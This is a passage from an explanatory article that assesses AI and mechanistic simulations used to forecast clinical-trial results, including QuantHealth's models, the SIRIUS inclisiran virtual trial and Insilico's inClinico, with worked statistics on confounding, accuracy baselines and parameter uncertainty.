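QuantHealth claims a much longer record than BioinvestGPT. The Tel Aviv company claims up to 90% accuracy across more than 600 simulated trials (Pennic, 2026, *QuantHealth Secures $45M for AI Clinical Simulation Platform*). Its chief medical officer, Francisco Beca, thinks such forecasts may soon make it unethical to run trials that will probably fail.

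### From health records to a trial result

QuantHealth starts with insurance claims and electronic health records that don't identify the patients. The company cites a database of 350 million people (Buntz, 2026, *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond*). The model it launched in 2025 used data from over 100 million (Sohail, 2025, *QuantHealth Unveils Its Large Real-World Drug Model in AWS Marketplace*).

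Each record is a timeline of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. A model trained on enough timelines can learn to continue a new one. QuantHealth hasn't explained in detail how its model does this, but *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a similar system. Its developers trained it on more than 200 million clinical records, and it generates a patient's future medical events one at a time. The simulated event rates and test results closely matched those of real patients. A model like this predicts what happens under ordinary care, which is roughly what a trial's control group receives.

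To add the drug, QuantHealth uses a knowledge graph, a network that connects items like drugs, proteins and diseases through facts such as "this drug blocks this protein". The model combines a patient's history with the drug's position in the graph and predicts how that patient would respond.

The last step is to add up the responses. Suppose 10,000 virtual patients fit a trial's entry criteria, and their average predicted risk of a heart attack within five years is 8% on placebo and 6% on the drug. The simulation then predicts 800 heart attacks without the drug and 600 with it. Repeating the virtual trial at the size planned for the real one gives the chance of a significant result.

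QuantHealth takes one to two months to build a model for a trial and can then test thousands of versions of the protocol within minutes, according to Frost & Sullivan's *Entrepreneurial Company of the Year* (2024), an award profile based partly on an interview with the company.

### Why patients got the drugs they got

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, but in ordinary care a doctor chooses who gets the drug, often for reasons that also affect how the patient will do. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can make a good drug look harmful.

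In an invented example, half of 2,000 patients are severely ill. A new drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter in both groups, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 120 of 800 died (15%) | 40 of 200 died (20%) |
| Mildly ill patients | 6 of 200 died (3%) | 32 of 800 died (4%) |
| Everyone | 126 of 1,000 died (12.6%) | 72 of 1,000 died (7.2%) |

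A model that used only the bottom row would estimate that the new drug raises the death rate by 75%. An analyst can fix this by comparing similarly ill patients, but only if the records show how ill each patient was, and they often don't. For example, a doctor may choose a drug because the patient looks frail, and never write that down.

Something similar happened in a study of two types of heart failure drug, described on the research site Synapse Social. Among 4,705 patients, the usual statistical adjustments gave a hazard ratio for death above 1, so the newer type looked worse. When the researchers used AI to match patients with similar electrocardiograms, the ratio fell to 0.84, in line with the randomised trial. The electrocardiograms apparently contained information about severity that the other data lacked. But the researchers knew 0.84 was right only because the trial had already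 been done.

Careful analysis can overcome confounding in some cases. Microsoft and the US hospital group Providence built TRIALSCOPE to reproduce past cancer trials from patient records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How AI Is Opening Up the Use of Real-World Data*. It uses statistical methods designed to separate cause from coincidence, and RAPS's *TRIALSCOPE using AI to scale real world data* reports that one of its simulations passed five validity checks. Mayo Clinic researchers used the records of nearly 60,000 heart failure patients to imitate 226 completed Phase 3 trials of 17 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure* reports that they got the right answer for all 17 drugs, seven of which had shown a benefit.

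That is an impressive result, even though 17 drugs provide much less independent evidence than "226 trials" suggests. But all these researchers studied drugs that patients in the records had already taken. Mayo Clinic calls this trial emulation, and distinguishes it from simulating how an existing treatment would work in a different population or disease. QuantHealth goes further by trying to predict the effects of new drugs.

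### A drug with no records

Orr Inbar, QuantHealth's chief executive, told Buntz that predicting how a patient will respond to a marketed drug is "the easy version". The company mainly works on drugs in Phase 1 or earlier, which almost nobody has taken.

The knowledge graph is supposed to bridge this gap. A model can turn each drug's links into a list of numbers, so that drugs with similar links get similar lists. During training, it learns how these lists relate to patients' responses. For a new drug, the modeller enters its targets and other known properties, and the model predicts responses much like those to drugs with similar lists.

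The forecast then depends on which neighbours the model ranks closest. Suppose a new heart drug resembles two older ones, which had hazard ratios of 0.80 and 0.95. If the model gives the first drug 60% of the weight, a simple average on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.86 for the new drug. If the weight is 40%, the prediction is 0.89. In a trial with about 780 heart attacks and strokes, that difference lowers the chance of success from 58% to 39%. QuantHealth's model is surely more sophisticated than a weighted average, but it has the same problem.

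Neighbouring drugs in a graph can also have very different results. Anifrolumab and litifilimab should be close together in any graph because both reduce the effects of type I interferon, but only anifrolumab is approved for lupus. A graph can also include a link that turns out to be wrong or misleading. Before pelacarsen failed, for example, most experts would have drawn a link from lower lipoprotein(a) to fewer heart attacks.

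To test whether a model can handle new drugs, researchers should leave some drugs out of its training data entirely. Otherwise the model can learn how each drug performs in some patients and predict the same result for others. *Predicting Therapeutic Outcome via Aligning Patient-Specific Knowledge Graph and Gene-Level Perturbation Representations* (2026) reports this test for a cancer model that combines a patient's gene activity with known drug targets. The model beat earlier methods on drugs it hadn't seen. That result is encouraging, but the model predicted which patients would respond, and forecasting a trial also requires estimating how much better treated patients would do than a control group.

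### The evolocumab forecast

Reuters reports that QuantHealth has published simulations of cholesterol drug trials. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026), which summarises a preprint by Perlman, Goldstein and colleagues, probably describes one of them. The summary doesn't name QuantHealth, but the method matches, since the researchers trained a model on patient records and a knowledge graph centred on drugs.

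They simulated VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the cholesterol-lowering antibody evolocumab. The real trial enrolled 12,257 people at high cardiovascular risk who had never had a heart attack or stroke, and followed them for a median of 4.6 years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025).

| | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
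|---|---|---|
| Simulation, major cardiovascular events at 54 months | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Real trial, narrower primary endpoint | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Real trial, broader primary endpoint | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.89 |

*Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports the real results. The trial had two primary endpoints, and the broader one also included procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Yesil Science compares the forecast only with the narrower endpoint, but the forecast was equally close to both.

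This forecast was accurate and far more specific than a verdict of "success". It was also fairly easy to make, Inbar's "easy version", because doctors had prescribed evolocumab for years. In 2017 a trial called FOURIER had tested the drug in people with more advanced disease and found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for almost the same events as the narrower endpoint. Someone who copied that number would have been off by 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the simulation. The trial being forecast had 779 events, and with that many, chance typically shifts the observed ratio by about 0.05, so one trial can't show which forecast was better. Success was also likely, because a trial with that many events would have had an 88% chance of a significant result if the true ratio had been 0.80.

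Yesil Science says the researchers locked the model and ran the simulation before the result was public. The positive headline result came out in October 2025, as TribeMD's *Evolocumab reduces cardiovascular events in primary prevention* shows, and the full result followed in November. The preprint appeared in August 2026. A dated copy of the forecast held by someone outside the team would show whether the forecast came first, but Yesil Science mentions none. The timing of BioinvestGPT's forecasts is better documented, since Reuters had them before the results were public.

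The researchers also ran the model on 22 past heart trials, which included 24 comparisons between treatments. When it predicted success, it was right 79% of the time (its precision), and it identified 89% of the real successes (its sensitivity). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.83. This score ignores correct predictions of failure, so predicting success every time can earn a high score if most comparisons succeed. Yesil Science doesn't report how many of the 24 did. If 17 did, predicting success every time would also have scored 0.83. If only 12 did, it would have scored 0.67, and the model's result would look much better by comparison.

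The model was also good at predicting which patients would have a heart attack or stroke. If one patient had an event and another didn't, it gave the first a higher risk 80–90% of the time. But a model could do this from age, smoking and blood pressure, without any information about the drug. One way to check whether a model uses information about the drug is to hide the drug's identity and see whether the forecasts get worse. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) applies an "intervention-blind" test to 7,207 registered trials.

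### Ulcerative colitis

According to Beasley, QuantHealth has also published simulations of drug trials in ulcerative colitis. She doesn't say which trials the company simulated, how many virtual patients it used, or how its forecasts compared with the results.

Colitis should be a harder test than heart attacks. A heart attack usually leads to a hospital stay, which appears in insurance claims. In colitis trials, doctors usually judge remission partly by looking inside the bowel with a camera, and claims don't include what they saw. When researchers used US and French claims data to imitate SUCCESS, a trial of the antibody infliximab with and without an older type of drug, they had to use substitutes such as hospital stays, bowel surgery and switches to another drug. Their findings agreed with the trial's, according to the medical news site POCN, but both treatments were already in use.

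Patients in records also differ from those in trials. At one specialist clinic, only 42.7% of 150 patients with moderate or severe ulcerative colitis could have joined any of seven Phase 3 trials, according to HealthDay's *Most adults with moderate to severe ulcerative colitis ineligible for RCTs* (2026). A modeller can exclude ineligible patients, but only if the records include the details needed to identify them.

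The control group's results are also hard to predict, because the placebo response varies greatly between colitis trials. *Addition of baseline histology and fecal calprotectin does not reduce placebo rates* pooled data on 3,067 patients from five trials and found that requiring objective signs of inflammation at the start did not lower the placebo response rate.

### What 90% accuracy means

QuantHealth's claimed accuracy has stayed about the same while the number of trials it has tested has grown. Frost & Sullivan put it at nearly 86% in 2024, when the company had tested its method on over 80 trials. The software site G2's *Quanthealth Reviews* lists 85% across more than 350 trials. Inbar gave a range of 80–90% in Practical AI in Healthcare's *AI Simulations of Clinical Trials* (2025). The latest claim, "up to 90%", may apply only to the disease area with the highest accuracy.

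The most detailed figures date from August 2024, when *QuantHealth's AI simulates 100+ clinical trials with 85% accuracy* (Buntz, 2024) listed them beside average success rates. This comparison is misleading because a success rate measures how often drugs work, not how often people predict the result correctly. It would be fairer to compare QuantHealth's accuracy with that of someone who always predicts the more common outcome.

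| Trials | QuantHealth's claimed accuracy | Average success rate | Accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 88% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Phase 3 | 83.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Cancer | 88% | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| Immune and inflammatory disease | 80% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Digestive disease | 83% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Respiratory disease | 84% | 31.4% | 68.6% |

QuantHealth is still ahead in every row, by 15 to 25 percentage points. But the last column assumes that the trials it simulated succeeded as often as the average. If the company had chosen mostly well-known Phase 3 successes, so that 80% of its trials had succeeded, predicting success every time would have scored 80%.

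Frost & Sullivan mentions both retrospective and prospective comparisons but doesn't say how many of each, which matters more than the total. In April 2026 Buntz noted that independent, peer-reviewed validation remained limited. Inbar accepted the burden of proof in Buntz (2023), *QuantHealth taking a data-driven predictive approach to simulate clinical trials*, saying the "onus is on us".

The benefits that QuantHealth reports for its customers also need checking. For a trial in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a life-threatening lung failure, the company simulated over 1,000 versions of the protocol. It recommended changes that it predicted would improve efficacy by 16.5%, shorten the trial by 11 months and require 251 fewer participants. But the best of 1,000 simulated protocols will usually look better than it is. If all 1,000 were equally good, and the model's errors were independent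 with a standard deviation of 5%, the top-scoring protocol would still appear about 16% better than average.

### How drugmakers use the forecasts now

Pharmaceutical companies are "dipping their toes" into simulating trials with AI, McKinsey's Alex Devereson told Beasley. Some build their own tools and others work with partners, for example to assess a drug before committing money to it. Pennic reports that QuantHealth works with 12 of the world's 20 largest drugmakers. That shows interest, but a partnership can range from a short pilot to routine use in decisions. Sanofi has been a customer, and its venture arm invested in QuantHealth in October 2025, according to QuantHealth (2025).

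Companies can also use simulations for many decisions less drastic than cancelling a trial, such as which entry criteria to set, which disease to test a drug in, or how to rank several drugs when they can afford to develop only one. QuantHealth says it ranked three possible drugs for inflammatory bowel disease in one project. *From Real-World Data (RWD) to In-Silico Design* describes how Merck KGaA, the German drugmaker, generates synthetic patients from medical records to check whether its findings hold under other plausible assumptions.

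Investors and acquirers want forecasts to help them value drugs. Suppose a buyer thinks a drug would be worth $10 billion if its trial succeeded and nothing if it failed, and gives it a 70% chance of success. The drug is worth $7 billion to that buyer. Now suppose a forecaster who is right 80% of the time, for good and bad drugs alike, predicts failure. The chance of success drops to 37% and the value to $3.7 billion. A prediction of success would instead raise the chance to 90% and the value to $9 billion. Forecasts could therefore make a large difference to a takeover price, provided the forecaster really is right 80% of the time.

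### Is it unethical to run a trial that will probably fail?

Beasley's company sells the forecasts that would be used to decide which trials to cancel. Beca asked him whether it was still ethical in 2026 to put patients in a trial that would most likely fail. He expects the answer will probably be no by 2027, 2028 or 2029. He wants fewer human trials, but said they will always be necessary.

In medical ethics, the principle of equipoise allows researchers to randomly assign patients to treatments only if there is real uncertainty about which is better. Otherwise, they would knowingly give some patients worse care. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty must exist in the expert community, so an individual doctor may have a hunch that one treatment is better as long as informed colleagues disagree.

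By this standard, a trial can be ethical even if it will probably fail, because experts are still uncertain about a drug with a 30% chance of working. In Citeline's data, 72% of Phase 2 programmes don't move on to Phase 3. If a high chance of failure were enough to make a trial unethical, most Phase 2 trials would have been unethical for decades.

Beca's argument gets stronger as the forecast gets more certain. An ineffective drug with side effects is worse than a placebo, so equipoise would disappear if experts had good reason to be nearly sure of failure. Participants face real risks. One patient in del-desiran's early trial suffered brain damage, and 19 people on pelacarsen had severe allergic reactions. In rare diseases, a hopeless trial also takes patients away from more promising ones.

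But experts would have to trust the forecast, and they don't yet have good reason to. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still calls conventional trials the benchmark and notes that simulations are much more mature for some parts of the body than for others. In the meantime, researchers could tell volunteers about a credible forecast of failure and let them decide whether to take part.

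### What the forecaster's mistakes cost

Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for Phase 3 and cancels every trial that a forecaster expects to fail. The forecaster is right about 80% of the good drugs, meaning those whose trials would succeed, and 80% of the bad ones. The table shows what happens if 55 of the drugs are good, which is about the usual rate for Phase 3, and if only 30 are.

| | 55 good drugs | 30 good drugs |
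|---|---|---|
| Bad drugs stopped | 36 | 56 |
| Good drugs stopped by mistake | 11 | 6 |
| Good drugs tested | 44 | 24 |
| Bad drugs tested | 9 | 14 |
| Success rate of the trials that go ahead | 83% | 63% |
| Chance that a stopped drug was good | 23% | 10% |

The success rate rises from 55% to 83% in the first case and more than doubles in the second. The company also avoids dozens of failed trials. But in the first case, almost one in four of the drugs it stops would have worked.

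Whether the company should cancel the trials depends on what a successful drug is worth. If each trial costs $200 million, testing all 47 stopped drugs in the first case would cost $9.4 billion and yield 11 successes, or about $855 million per success. Cancelling makes sense only if a successful drug is worth less than that. In the second case, the threshold is about $2.1 billion. Novartis expected del-desiran to sell over $5 billion a year at its peak. A company that expects sales on that scale should probably run the trial even after a forecaster with 80% accuracy predicts failure.

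This calculation leaves out the patients who would have benefited. In VESALIUS-CV, 8.0% of people on placebo had a major cardiovascular event within five years, compared with 6.2% on evolocumab. If a million similar people took the drug for five years, about 18,000 fewer would have such an event. If a mistaken forecast stopped a trial like this, the harm to those patients could far outweigh the money the company saved.

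### Mistakes that nobody sees

A failed trial exposes a wrong forecast of success, but if a company cancels a trial because of a wrong forecast of failure, no result will reveal the mistake. In the first case above, the company would see 44 successes and 9 failures, but never learn that it had stopped 11 good drugs.

This can make a worse forecaster look better. A very pessimistic one might stop 43 of the 45 bad drugs and 33 of the 55 good ones. Only 24 trials would go ahead, and 22 of them would succeed. The visible success rate would be 92%, higher than the first forecaster's 83%, but the company would lose three times as many good drugs.

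The error can also reinforce itself. If developers retrain the model only on trials that went ahead, the new data will leave out any stopped drugs that would have worked. If companies followed the advice of an algorithm with the bias that Biogen's Diana Gallagher described, they would run fewer lupus trials, leaving even fewer successes to train it on.

A company could check the forecasts by running a random sample of the cancelled trials anyway. If it ran 10 of the 47, it should expect two or three to succeed if the forecaster is as good as the one in the table, and five or six if the forecaster has no skill. Few companies would want to pay for that. A cheaper option is to start the trial, plan an early look at the data, and stop if the drug shows little sign of working. This exposes fewer patients to a drug that doesn't work, without cancelling trials of drugs that might.

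Forecasters can also be tested on trials that will go ahead whatever they predict. BioinvestGPT's July forecasts were for trials like these, which the sponsors had already started and which didn't depend on its advice. QuantHealth could likewise forecast trials run by companies that aren't its customers.

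## Inclisiran: a heart-drug trial simulated with equations of disease

SIRIUS, a virtual trial of the cholesterol drug inclisiran, is a mechanistic simulation, which means it uses equations for the disease rather than patterns in patient records. Novartis, which sells the drug as Leqvio, ran the trial with the French company Nova In Silico, then called Novadiscovery. The companies have published much more about their method than BioinvestGPT has.

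Inclisiran is a small interfering RNA, like the active part of del-desiran. Two injections a year roughly halve LDL cholesterol, and regulators approved the drug for that effect before anyone had shown that it prevents heart attacks. In *In-silico trial emulation to predict the cardiovascular protection of new lipid-lowering drugs*, Angoulvant, Granjeon-Noriot and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether it does, several years before results from the real trials could be available.

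### From an injection to a heart attack

*Modélisation in silico et prédiction du risque cardiovasculaire* (Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant, 2026) describes the model as three linked parts that calculate cholesterol levels, the effects of drugs on those levels, and the growth and rupture of plaques in the arteries. The equations below are simplified illustrations, not the ones in SIRIUS.

Inclisiran leaves the blood within about two days but stays active in liver cells for months. There it destroys the messenger RNA for a protein called PCSK9. Modellers often describe this kind of effect with a curve that levels off:

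share of PCSK9 production blocked = A / (A + A₅₀)

A is the amount of active drug in the liver, and A₅₀ is the amount that blocks half of production. If A is 16 times A₅₀ after an injection, the drug blocks 94% of production. When three-quarters of the drug has gone, the rest still blocks 80%, which helps explain why two injections a year can be enough.

PCSK9 makes liver cells destroy the receptors that remove LDL from the blood. With less PCSK9, the cells keep more receptors and clear LDL faster:

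rate of change of LDL = production − k × LDL

LDL stops changing when production equals clearance, so it settles at production divided by k. If the body produces 27 mg/dL a day and k is 0.3 per day, LDL settles at 90 mg/dL. If the drug doubles k to 0.6, LDL falls to 45 mg/dL.

The next step is plaque. LDL particles enter the artery wall, where immune cells engulf them and swell into foam cells, and these build up into fatty streaks and then plaques, as the review *Computationally Modelling Cholesterol Metabolism and Atherosclerosis* describes. When a plaque ruptures, it can cause a heart attack or stroke. A very simple equation for this step is:

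rate of change of P = r × (L − P)

P stands for how dangerous the plaques are and L for LDL, both relative to their levels before treatment, so both start at 1. If the drug halves LDL, P moves gradually from 1 towards 0.5, at a speed set by r. This equation is much harder to get right than the ones for cholesterol, because no test directly measures how likely a plaque is to rupture, while a blood test shows the fall in LDL within weeks.

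SIRIUS is only partly mechanistic. Its plaque equations simulate heart attacks and strokes, but Balmus and colleagues report that cardiovascular deaths come from a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how patients' characteristics affect their risk over time.

### Making virtual patients

The SIRIUS population has 204,691 virtual patients. All have had a heart attack, a stroke or symptomatic artery disease in the legs, and all have an LDL level of at least 70 mg/dL despite treatment. The average age is 62.5, 75% are men, and 82.4% have had a heart attack. They all take high-intensity statins, and about a fifth also take ezetimibe, an older cholesterol pill. The modellers drew each patient's parameters from distributions in published clinical data.

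Drawing parameters separately can produce implausible patients. In the LDL equation, a modeller might draw a production rate of 60 mg/dL a day and a k of 0.2 for the same patient. Each value might be realistic by itself, but together they give an LDL level of 300 mg/dL. That would be extraordinary in someone on a high-intensity statin, so the modeller would discard this patient.

Balmus and colleagues describe how another team did this for hepatitis B. The team fitted a model of the infection to data from 386 patients, generated 100,000 virtual patients, and rejected about 12% of them as physiologically infeasible. It then matched the rest to real patients' pre-treatment levels of a viral protein. In both the virtual and real trials, patients who started with less of the protein responded better, but the share of patients who cleared it differed between the two.

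The review also gives an example of weighting from a model of pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). To reproduce five past trials whose participants differed in how ill they were, the model's developers used the same 4,909 virtual patients each time but changed the weights so that each severity class had the same share as in the real trial.

Weights can only correct for characteristics the model includes. A virtual population could match the pelacarsen trial on age, sex and lipoprotein(a) level and still have the wrong mix of particle sizes.

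SIRIUS also puts a copy of every virtual patient in each arm, which no real trial can do, so there are no chance differences between the groups at the start. The usual confidence interval is meaningless here, because simulating more patients would narrow it without making the equations more accurate. Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant therefore recommend prediction intervals, which reflect the variation between virtual patients and the uncertainty in the model.

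### Checking the model against other drugs

Modellers first calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces known results, then validate it on results they didn't use for calibration. The conference abstract *Predicted efficacy of inclisiran compared to active comparators on cardiovascular outcomes* lists two calibration trials: FOURIER, the 2017 evolocumab trial, and ORION-10, which measured how far inclisiran lowers LDL. The validation trials included ORION-11, another LDL trial of inclisiran, and ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, which tested whether the antibody alirocumab prevents cardiovascular events.

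The model reproduced the validation results, but these tests were retrospective. Evolocumab and alirocumab both block PCSK9, so the tests are relevant to inclisiran but show little about how the model would do with a drug that works differently.

The team has made one forward-looking test, on Merck's pill enlicitide, which also blocks PCSK9. Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant report that they recalibrated the model and predicted a 54.5% fall in LDL before the Phase 3 results came out in November 2025. The actual fall was 55.8% (Steinzor, 2026, *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*).

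The forecast was accurate but not hard to make. In Phase 2, a slightly lower dose of enlicitide had reduced LDL by about 59%, so copying that number would have given an error of about 3 points, compared with 1.3 for the model. The test also covers only the cholesterol equations. The plaque equations most need testing, because pelacarsen lowered its target in the blood about as well as hoped and still didn't prevent heart attacks.

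### The prediction

The simulation finished on 15 December 2023, according to BiotechHunter's *In Silico Study Assessing the Impact of Inclisiran*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. A cardiology journal published the results in 2025, a year before there were results from any real outcome trial of inclisiran. The timing is therefore better documented than that of the evolocumab forecast that Yesil Science covered.

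SIRIUS predicted that inclisiran would lower LDL by 49.7% on average, with these effects over five years:

| Outcome | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal ischaemic stroke (the main combined outcome) | 25.2% |
| Heart attack, fatal or not | 34.8% |
| Ischaemic stroke, fatal or not | 26.0% |
| Major loss of blood flow to a limb | 34.1% |
| Cardiovascular death | 7.1% |

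Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant argue that readers should treat such results as probability distributions, but their article gives no interval for the 25.2%. The conference abstract, which compares inclisiran with other drugs, gives predicted hazard ratios of 0.82 against ezetimibe, with a "low degree of prediction uncertainty", and 1.01 against evolocumab, with a "medium" degree. A numerical range would be easier to check than these verbal ratings, as it would be for BioinvestGPT's "weak clinical benefit".

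A one-line calculation gives almost the same forecast as the full model. In earlier trials, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L cut events by about 22%. Most of the virtual patients took a statin without ezetimibe, and their median LDL at the start was 91.1 mg/dL. A 49.7% reduction from that level is about 45 mg/dL, or 1.17 mmol/L, so the predicted cut in events is 1 − 0.78^1.17, or 25%. After five years, simulated LDL was 48.3 mg/dL with inclisiran and 77.2 mg/dL with ezetimibe. For that comparison, the same formula gives a hazard ratio of 0.83, and SIRIUS gave 0.82.

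This agreement suggests that the model behaves as expected. But if a real trial finds a 25% reduction, it will support the simple formula just as much as SIRIUS. Showing that the equations add something would require correct predictions about things the formula doesn't cover, such as how the benefit differs between heart attacks and deaths. Even then, a forecaster could predict that difference by copying the results of FOURIER, which found 27% fewer heart attacks on evolocumab but no fewer cardiovascular deaths.

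Novartis, which sponsored SIRIUS, also had a commercial interest in a good result. Several of its employees co-wrote the design paper, and Denis Angoulvant, who led the work, declares payments from the company until 2024. These ties are a reason to publish the full equations and parameters, though the forecast agrees with the simple formula, so it is unlikely that anyone inflated it much.

### What the real trials have found

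The first real outcome trial, ORION-4, randomly assigned 16,124 people in the US and UK with established artery disease to inclisiran or placebo. HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) reported in November that the drug significantly reduced cardiovascular events. But Novartis is withholding the hazard ratio until it publishes the full results in 2027, according to *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial* (Steinzor, 2026). The second trial, VICTORION-2 PREVENT, has no reported results yet.

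For now, the forecast can be compared only with smaller studies of inclisiran and trials of similar drugs. Ray's *Inclisiran and cardiovascular events* pooled three inclisiran trials designed to measure cholesterol. The review *Current usage of inclisiran for cardiovascular diseases* gives the range for the PCSK9 antibodies.

| Source | Reduction in cardiovascular events |
|---|---|
| SIRIUS forecast, five years | 25.2% |
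| Simple formula based on LDL | 25% |
| PCSK9 antibodies in outcome trials | 15–20% |
| Evolocumab in VESALIUS-CV, narrower endpoint | 25% (95% confidence interval 14% to 35%) |
| Three pooled inclisiran trials, exploratory | 25% (6% to 40%) |
| ORION-4 | Significant, size unpublished |
| VICTORION-2 PREVENT | Pending |

The pooled inclisiran result was public in 2022, before the simulation ran. It is too imprecise to support firm conclusions, but it already made 25% a natural guess.

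ORION-4's success is consistent with the SIRIUS forecast but only weakly supports it. If 10% of the placebo group had an event, any reduction of about 10% or more would have been significant, so the true benefit could be less than half of what SIRIUS predicted. The trial was also likely to succeed under almost any reasonable assumption about the drug's effect, because a true reduction of just 15% would have given the trial an 88% chance of a significant result.

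When ORION-4's results come out, comparing them directly with 25.2% won't be quite fair. SIRIUS counts all cardiovascular deaths, while ORION-4 includes only those from coronary heart disease. ORION-4 also counts urgent procedures to reopen the heart's arteries, which SIRIUS leaves out. Nova In Silico could fix this by rerunning the simulation with ORION-4's patients and endpoint and publishing the new forecast before Novartis releases the hazard ratio.

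VICTORION-2 PREVENT will be a closer match because it uses the same combined outcome and LDL threshold as SIRIUS, according to *Design of VICTORION-2 Prevent* by Steg, Goodman and colleagues. Chance will still affect the comparison. If the trial records 1,400 events and the true reduction is exactly 25.2%, the observed reduction has a 95% chance of falling between about 17% and 33%. An observed reduction of 20% would therefore be consistent with both the forecast and the antibody trials.

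Missed doses could also make the drug's benefit smaller than forecast. Balmus and colleagues point out that virtual trials generally leave out non-adherence and dosing errors. If missed injections made the average fall in LDL 15% smaller than in the simulation, the simple formula would predict a 22% cut in events instead of 25%. The forecast could then be a little too high even if the plaque equations were right.

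### Two sets of parameters that fit the same trial

A model that reproduces every past trial can still be wrong about the next one, because different parameter values can fit the same data. Modellers can't measure most parameters directly. Balmus and colleagues note that the data for calibrating a patient's model are typically incomplete, and that available methods can estimate only a limited number of parameters at once. Modellers therefore fix some parameters at population averages and adjust the others.

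The plaque equation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a drug halves LDL, so that P moves from 1 towards 0.5 at speed r. Suppose too that a share s of cardiovascular events depends on P, while the rest have causes the drug doesn't affect. At any moment, the drug then reduces the event rate by s × (1 − P).

One modeller thinks plaques respond quickly to lower LDL, but that only about half of events depend on them. Another thinks plaques respond slowly, but that all events depend on them. Averaging the reduction over the length of a trial gives these forecasts:

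| | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of response, r | 2 per year | 0.5 per year |
| Share of events that depend on plaque, s | 49% | 100% |
| Reduction in a two-year trial | 18% | 18% |
| Reduction in a five-year trial | 22% | 32% |

If the only evidence is a two-year trial that found an 18% reduction, both models fit it perfectly, but their predictions for a five-year trial differ by 10 percentage points. Enrolling more patients in the two-year trial would make the 18% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict that result.

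The timing of events within the trial could, in principle, help distinguish the two models. Over the first six months, the fast model predicts a 9% reduction and the slow one 6%. But if the trial records 400 events in that time, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 10 points, far more than the 3-point difference between the models.

SIRIUS has a version of this problem because its forecast covers five years, while FOURIER followed patients for a median of only 2.2. Older statin trials lasted about five years and show how the benefit of lower LDL builds up over time, so they probably rule out the most extreme combinations. No comparable trials existed for lipoprotein(a) when pelacarsen was being tested, which is a good reason to trust a simulation of an LDL drug more than one of a drug with a new target.

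### How modellers deal with this

Modellers often start with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the parameters and see how much the forecast moves. Changing one at a time can hide how much a parameter matters. In the fast model, raising r, the speed of response, by 10% barely changes the five-year forecast. But the slow model, which fits the data just as well, has a quarter of the fast model's speed and about twice its share of events, and its forecast is 10 points higher. A global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together and can find such combinations. Balmus and colleagues report that modellers increasingly use it to decide which parameters to adjust for each patient.

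A modeller can also keep every set of parameters that fits the data, called an ensemble, and run the virtual trial with all of them. In the example, the modeller would report a reduction of between 22% and 32% instead of a single number. A company deciding whether to pay for a five-year trial would learn that both versions predict a worthwhile benefit, but that its size is uncertain.

An ensemble covers only the uncertainty in the parameters, though. If the equations leave out something important, every version will be wrong in the same way. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% and greatly raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. A model that linked events only to cholesterol would have predicted a benefit whatever its parameters. In a large trial that Pfizer stopped in 2006, the drug increased cardiovascular events by 25%, possibly because it also raised blood pressure. Models that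 learn from records have a similar weakness. Yesil Science notes that the evolocumab model can't predict side effects that have no precedent in its data.

The best test is a numerical forecast made before the result, which Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant call the highest level of evidence for a model. Such a test can expose missing biology as well as wrong parameters. If the fast model above is right and a five-year trial records 1,400 events, the observed reduction will usually fall between 13% and 30%, which would probably rule out the slow model's 32%. But if the modellers then adjust their parameters to fit the result, they need another trial to test the adjustment, as BioinvestGPT does after pelacarsen.

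## Insilico's inClinico and language models: predicting results without simulating patients

For inclisiran, a one-line formula gave almost the same forecast as a simulation with 204,691 virtual patients, so forecasters may not need virtual patients. A program can read a description of a trial, compare it with past trials and directly estimate its probability of success. This is also much faster. QuantHealth takes one to two months to build a model for a trial, while a language model can answer a question about it in minutes.

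Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, built an early system of this kind, called inClinico, and has sold access to it since November 2022.

### How inClinico scores a trial

inClinico estimates the chance that a drug in Phase 2 will move on to Phase 3. It combines three scores, according to Borfitz (2023), in *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*:

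- The target score rates how promising it is to treat this disease by acting on this protein. It comes from a large knowledge graph, like the one QuantHealth uses.
- The design score depends on features such as the number of patients, the number of arms, the blinding and the countries involved. In neuroscience trials, for example, the placebo effect seems to be larger in the United States than elsewhere.
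- The eligibility score depends on who may join the trial, including which other illnesses they may have.

Insilico trained inClinico on more than 55,000 Phase 2 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. The company's product page also lists 30 million publications, 3 million research grants and 3.8 million patents as sources, and mentions data on the scientists involved in a study.

A user can get a target score by entering only a target and a disease. The program gave a score of 93% to an enzyme that regulates cholesterol, paired with coronary artery disease, without simulating any patients.

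### A test on later trials

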